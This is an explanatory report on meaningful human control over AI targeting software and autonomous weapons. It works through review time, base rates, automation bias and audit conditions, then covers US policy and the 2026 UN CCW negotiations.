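Meaningful human control requires that people have enough information, time and authority to decide on the use of force, and that they can answer for what they decide. A rule that a person must approve every strike does not ensure this, because an officer can follow it by approving each strike after a 20-second glance. To control a strike, a reviewer needs both the power to refuse it and more information than the software's label.

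Several weaker terms are easy to confuse with "meaningful human control." "Human in the loop" roughly matches what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, and "human on the loop" is closest to its operator-supervised weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

| Term | What it requires | How it can exist without meaningful control |
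|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | No attack starts until a person approves it | The person approves whatever appears on the screen |
| Veto, or human on the loop | A person can stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead | The attack is over before the person understands it |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The design of US weapons lets commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force | Nobody has stated which level is appropriate |
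| Legal responsibility | The law can hold someone to account for the attack | An officer takes the blame for a strike she had no means of checking |

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that last position a "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame and shields the rest of the system, much as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Legal responsibility is still necessary, but having someone's name on a form is poor evidence that they were in control.

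### Three accounts of control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into the UN debate in 2013. It argued that hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. In 2016 the group listed what such control requires: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability. The user's information has to cover both the technology and the place where people use it. For an AI targeting aid, it must include the local base rate of true targets, because a reviewer who doesn't know that rate cannot tell whether a recommendation is probably right.

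The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for the outcome.

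"System" here includes the staff and the databases. If commanders want to spare schools, the target list has to change when a building becomes a school. The entry for the Minab school did not change, so that system failed the tracking condition no matter how many officers approved the strike. But this account does not require a person to review each strike. A machine that reliably responded to the right reasons, under an informed person who answered for it, could meet its requirements. The tracing condition is the weak point, because an army can satisfy it on paper by getting a general's signature.

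In the ICRC's view, the law requires people to make the legal determinations, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and a technical indicator cannot replace their judgment. They therefore need time to scrutinise the software's output independently and check it against another source, and they need to be able to disregard it.

The ICRC also warns about software that merges many steps, each of which once involved a person, into a single output. If a strike plan rests on five judgments, each 98 percent likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the whole plan is right only about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). A reviewer who sees only the finished plan cannot find the weak step and can only decide whether to trust the system.

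### The argument for less review

All three accounts face an objection that grows stronger as the software improves.

1. Review exists to reduce wrong strikes and missed targets.
2. The software errs less often than the people who review it.
3. When a less accurate judge overrules a more accurate one, the result is usually worse.
4. So review should shrink as the software improves, and eventually stop.

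Research outside the military provides good evidence for the third step. In 1989 the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed studies of clinicians who could overrule a statistical formula. The clinicians generally did worse than the formula alone because they found too many exceptions. The earlier calculation of the value of review also supports this step. If a reviewer's skill stays fixed as the system becomes more accurate, the harm from the real targets she rejects eventually outweighs the benefit of the false ones she catches.

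People can also die when a reviewer overrules a correct system. Suppose air defence software raises 100 alarms, of which 99 are missiles and one is a friendly jet with a crew of two. As in the earlier example of a ship under attack, each missile that nobody engages kills 20 sailors on average. A reviewer who catches half of the software's mistakes and wrongly rejects 5 percent of its correct alarms would, on average, save one life and cause 99 deaths. People do misread correct data under real conditions, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

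### Testing the premises

The claim that the software errs less often must specify the task. Software may identify missile launchers better than any analyst and still have no information about whether the crew is surrendering or whether a clinic has opened next door. A reviewer who stops a strike for either reason is answering a question that the accuracy figure does not cover, without overruling the identification.

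Even for identification, somebody measured the accuracy under particular conditions. The ICRC notes that machine learning systems can fail in ways that testers cannot anticipate, and that enemies deliberately behave in ways that make training data obsolete. Suppose a commander is 95 percent sure that a tested precision of 99 percent still holds, and allows a 5 percent chance that the enemy has changed its camouflage and precision has dropped to 60 percent. The expected share of wrong recommendations is

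0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

About two-thirds of the expected errors come from the one-in-twenty chance that the test no longer applies. Auditing a random sample would probably show whether it still applies with less work than reviewing every case, but someone has to run the audit and have the power to act on the results.

Meehl gave the best-known reason to overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. A targeting reviewer can likewise be right to reject the software's recommendation, even if she is much worse than the software at identifying buildings from their rooftops. Suppose the recommendation makes the odds 99 to 1 that a building is a barracks, but the reviewer then sees children arriving with satchels at eight in the morning. If that sight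 is 1,000 times as common at schools as at barracks, the odds become 99 to 1,000, and the probability of a barracks falls to 9 percent.

The clinicians made the mistake of finding too many exceptions to statistical predictions. A force can limit the same mistake among its reviewers by asking them to name the evidence behind each refusal and by auditing whether those refusals were right. Refusals based on a feeling about the picture the system has already assessed deserve much less weight than those based on separate evidence.

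Software also repeats its mistakes. A confused analyst spoils her own cases, while a fault in shared software spoils every case of that kind, everywhere, until someone notices. Suppose one fault will produce 20 wrong recommendations in a campaign, and the reviewer has a chance c of recognising each one. If she can only reject the case in front of her, 20 × (1 − c) get through. If her first catch lets her halt all recommendations of that kind, the average number that get through is about

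(1 − c) ÷ c

When c is 50 percent, that is 1 wrong strike instead of 10. When c is 10 percent, the formula gives 9 wrong strikes, or about 8 with the limit of 20 cases, instead of 18. The calculation assumes that she recognises the pattern and that her catches are independent. A defender may rightly add that engineers can correct shared software once for everyone, which is another reason to give someone the power to halt it.

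The remaining reply concerns answerability. A state owes the relatives of a person it killed by mistake an explanation they can contest, and a score of 0.93 does not give them that. But this does not obviously require a reviewer for each strike, because whoever approved the software and set its threshold could answer for the results. It would also be strange to accept more civilian deaths just so that a particular officer can answer for each one.

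The argument holds against some reviews of individual cases, especially where there are only seconds to decide and missed threats kill many people. It does not support reducing human control in general. In air defence, people can still choose when to switch the automatic mode on and off and which objects it may engage. For strikes planned over days, the premise that the reviewer knows less than the software is often false, or would be if she had the evidence and time to examine it.

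### Conditions an inspector could check

"Meaningful" is too vague to inspect, but six conditions would cover most of what the three accounts ask for.

| Condition | How to check it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer knows the local base rate and precision | Ask her how many of the last 100 recommendations were wrong, and compare her answer with an audit | Combat simulations |
| She has evidence that the software did not use | Trace each item in the target file to its origin | Probability theory and accident reports |
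| She has enough time | Measure how many errors she catches in reviews of different lengths | Principle; no study establishes a safe minimum |
| She can refuse | Count refusals and find out what happened after each | Principle and officers' accounts |
| Testers measure her on planted errors | Inspect her catch rate and her false-rejection rate | Laboratory search tasks and airport practice, but no targeting trials |
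| A named person sets the threshold and records why | Read the record | Principle |

Knowing the precision helps but is probably not sufficient, as the failed warning about delayed map positions suggests.

Enough time for review could be defined as the point after which reviewers catch few additional errors. Suppose they catch 10 percent of planted errors in ten seconds, 60 percent in ten minutes and 61 percent in an hour. Ten minutes is then about enough for that kind of error, and catching the rest will require different evidence.

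Authority is the hardest condition to observe, because a reviewer who agrees with a recommendation and one who merely obeys it both click "approve". The refusal rate can help distinguish them. At 99 percent precision, a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of real targets in testing should refuse about 54 of 1,000 recommendations. If the record shows none, the outcomes do not reflect the judgment she showed in testing. A superior may be reversing her refusals, or she may have learned not to make them.

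The record of the threshold should give the assumed base rate, the hit and false-alarm rates with their source, how heavily a wrong strike was weighed against a missed target, the expected number of wrong targets, and the result that would halt the programme. Nobody has shown that keeping such a record prevents wrong strikes. It is still needed because setting the threshold is the most consequential choice, and without a record the person who made it is hard to identify, so the tracing condition fails.

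These details belong in the procedures of the units that do the work. Formal doctrine does not yet include such procedures, so an article on the Australian Army's website The Cove contains five draft examples.

### Ten seconds or an hour

A more accurate system can be under weaker human control. Consider two hypothetical systems that each produce 1,000 recommendations. The first is 99 percent precise, and its reviewers spend ten seconds on each recommendation, looking at the same picture the software used. The second is 70 percent precise, and its reviewers spend an hour on each, using separate sources. Suppose reviewers of the first system catch 10 percent of its errors and reject 1 percent of real targets, while reviewers of the second catch 90 percent of its errors and reject 5 percent of real targets.

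| | 99% precise, ten seconds | 70% precise, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations before review | 10 | 300 |
| Wrong strikes after review | 9 | 30 |
| Real targets struck | 980 | 665 |
| Precision after review | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| Reviewers' time | 2.8 hours | 1,000 hours |

The quick reviewer fails the conditions on time and separate evidence, and a test with planted errors would reveal this. The slow reviewer can meet every condition that applies to her, but human control does not make up for poor software. The system with slow review still strikes more than three times as many wrong targets, and its reviewers would have to catch 98 percent of errors to match the other system's precision.

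The comparison changes when wrong strikes are counted per hour of review. A quick reviewer approves about three an hour, while a slow reviewer approves one every 33 hours. A force that used the faster system to attack many more targets could easily kill more civilians.

The faster system also depends entirely on its 99 percent precision. If an enemy's new tactics cut that to 70 percent, the ten-second check would let through 270 wrong strikes instead of 9. Thorough checks of a small random sample would probably reveal the change. For example, analysts could fully investigate 20 randomly chosen recommendations before each batch of strikes, and the force could stop the batch if three or more were wrong. This rule would stop 96 percent of batches at 70 percent precision, but only about one in 1,000 at 99 percent. If the analysts made as many mistakes as the one-hour reviewers, however, the rule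 would wrongly stop about one good batch in nine, so someone would have to recheck the rejected cases before the force stopped a batch.

The ten-second system could be under meaningful control if it had such a sample, a halting rule and a named person accountable for both. The auditors and whoever approved the threshold would exercise that control, and the ten-second click would contribute almost nothing. The ICRC's requirement would still not be met unless a person also made the legal judgment about each attack, which usually takes far longer than ten seconds for planned strikes on buildings.

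### US policy in 2026

The main US policy is still the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in Department of Defense weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Department of Defense summary adds that a weapon must have demonstrated its performance and reliability "under realistic conditions". If realistic conditions include a realistic base rate, this comes close to a requirement for local precision. The requirement about judgment does not mention review time, separate evidence or planted errors.

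The directive also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It clearly covers software inside a missile but probably not a planning tool that ranks buildings for human staff, even though the planning tool may have more influence on who is killed.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revised Pentagon directive missed a chance to clear up ambiguities, because it reused the human-judgment clause of the 2012 version. The Senate Armed Services Committee has since adopted the same phrase in its draft defence bill for 2027. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive, but the bill's wording doesn't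 specify a level of human judgment either.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, according to Tan's (2026) *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua summary of a Washington Post investigation.

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their warning applies to the bill as well as to current practice, because an officer who approves a target every ten seconds could still be said to exercise "ultimate human responsibility".

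### The UN text

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Their expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of an instrument on these weapons. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus on weapons has drawn attention away from decision-support software, which may matter more.

The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit a weapon's autonomous operation by type of target, duration, area and number of engagements. They should test weapons in realistic simulations and train operators in their limitations. They should also "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", which is the problem the reviewer faces.

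That line would have little effect unless somebody measured the bias. This could be done by planting errors, but the draft did not require it. The line also did not mention under-reliance, so a state could satisfy it by training operators to reject more advice, whether right or wrong. *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for negotiations to make the text legally binding.

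The text may not cover AI targeting aids at all. The report the group adopted on 4 September 2026 describes a weapon combined with other technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without a human operator's intervention. An aid that can only make recommendations does not fit that description by itself. But EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the components need only be "operating together", so an analytical program that feeds information to a weapon might count as part of it.

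The chair's explanation, in a United Nations transcript, narrows the gap a little. Staff who choose a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but if they specify only a class, such as missile launchers, and the system identifies which objects belong to it, the system can still count as autonomous. Software like that in the running example identifies objects in this way, so the text would probably cover it if it were connected to weapons that could fire without approval.

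Before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had urged states to keep the paragraph on human judgment and control and the requirements for realistic testing and predictability. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called those requirements essential to making control meaningful. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers one day and civilians the next. In this report's terms, the restriction would limit these weapons to classes of objects with a high base rate of lawful targets.

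IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that US and Russian diplomats at the session forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. Tan adds that the deletions included requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation, and that the changes came in a closed meeting to which each country brought about ten lawyers. Austria's public statement supports part of this account. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

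The order of the words also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so "human" could be read as describing only the judgment. Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because, as its delegate said in another United Nations transcript, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch had earlier asked for a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, whatever term was used.

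States disagree more about what control involves than about whether they want it. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control matters but that each state should choose its form and methods. Under that approach, a state could choose a ten-second click as its form of human control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists as an open question whether people can exercise judgment and control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target.

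China welcomed the September report and asked for a mandate acceptable to all sides. Its own 2022 proposal was narrow because it called weapons unacceptable only if they combined several features, including no human control throughout a task and no way to end it. It would not cover a targeting aid that had any human approval step. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a still narrower joint position, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves out conventional targeting.

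In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the text. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was sufficient. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty supporter's viewpoint. The draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning, but by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

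JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. That decision also requires consensus, so any single member can block it. The ICRC regretted the conference's outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.
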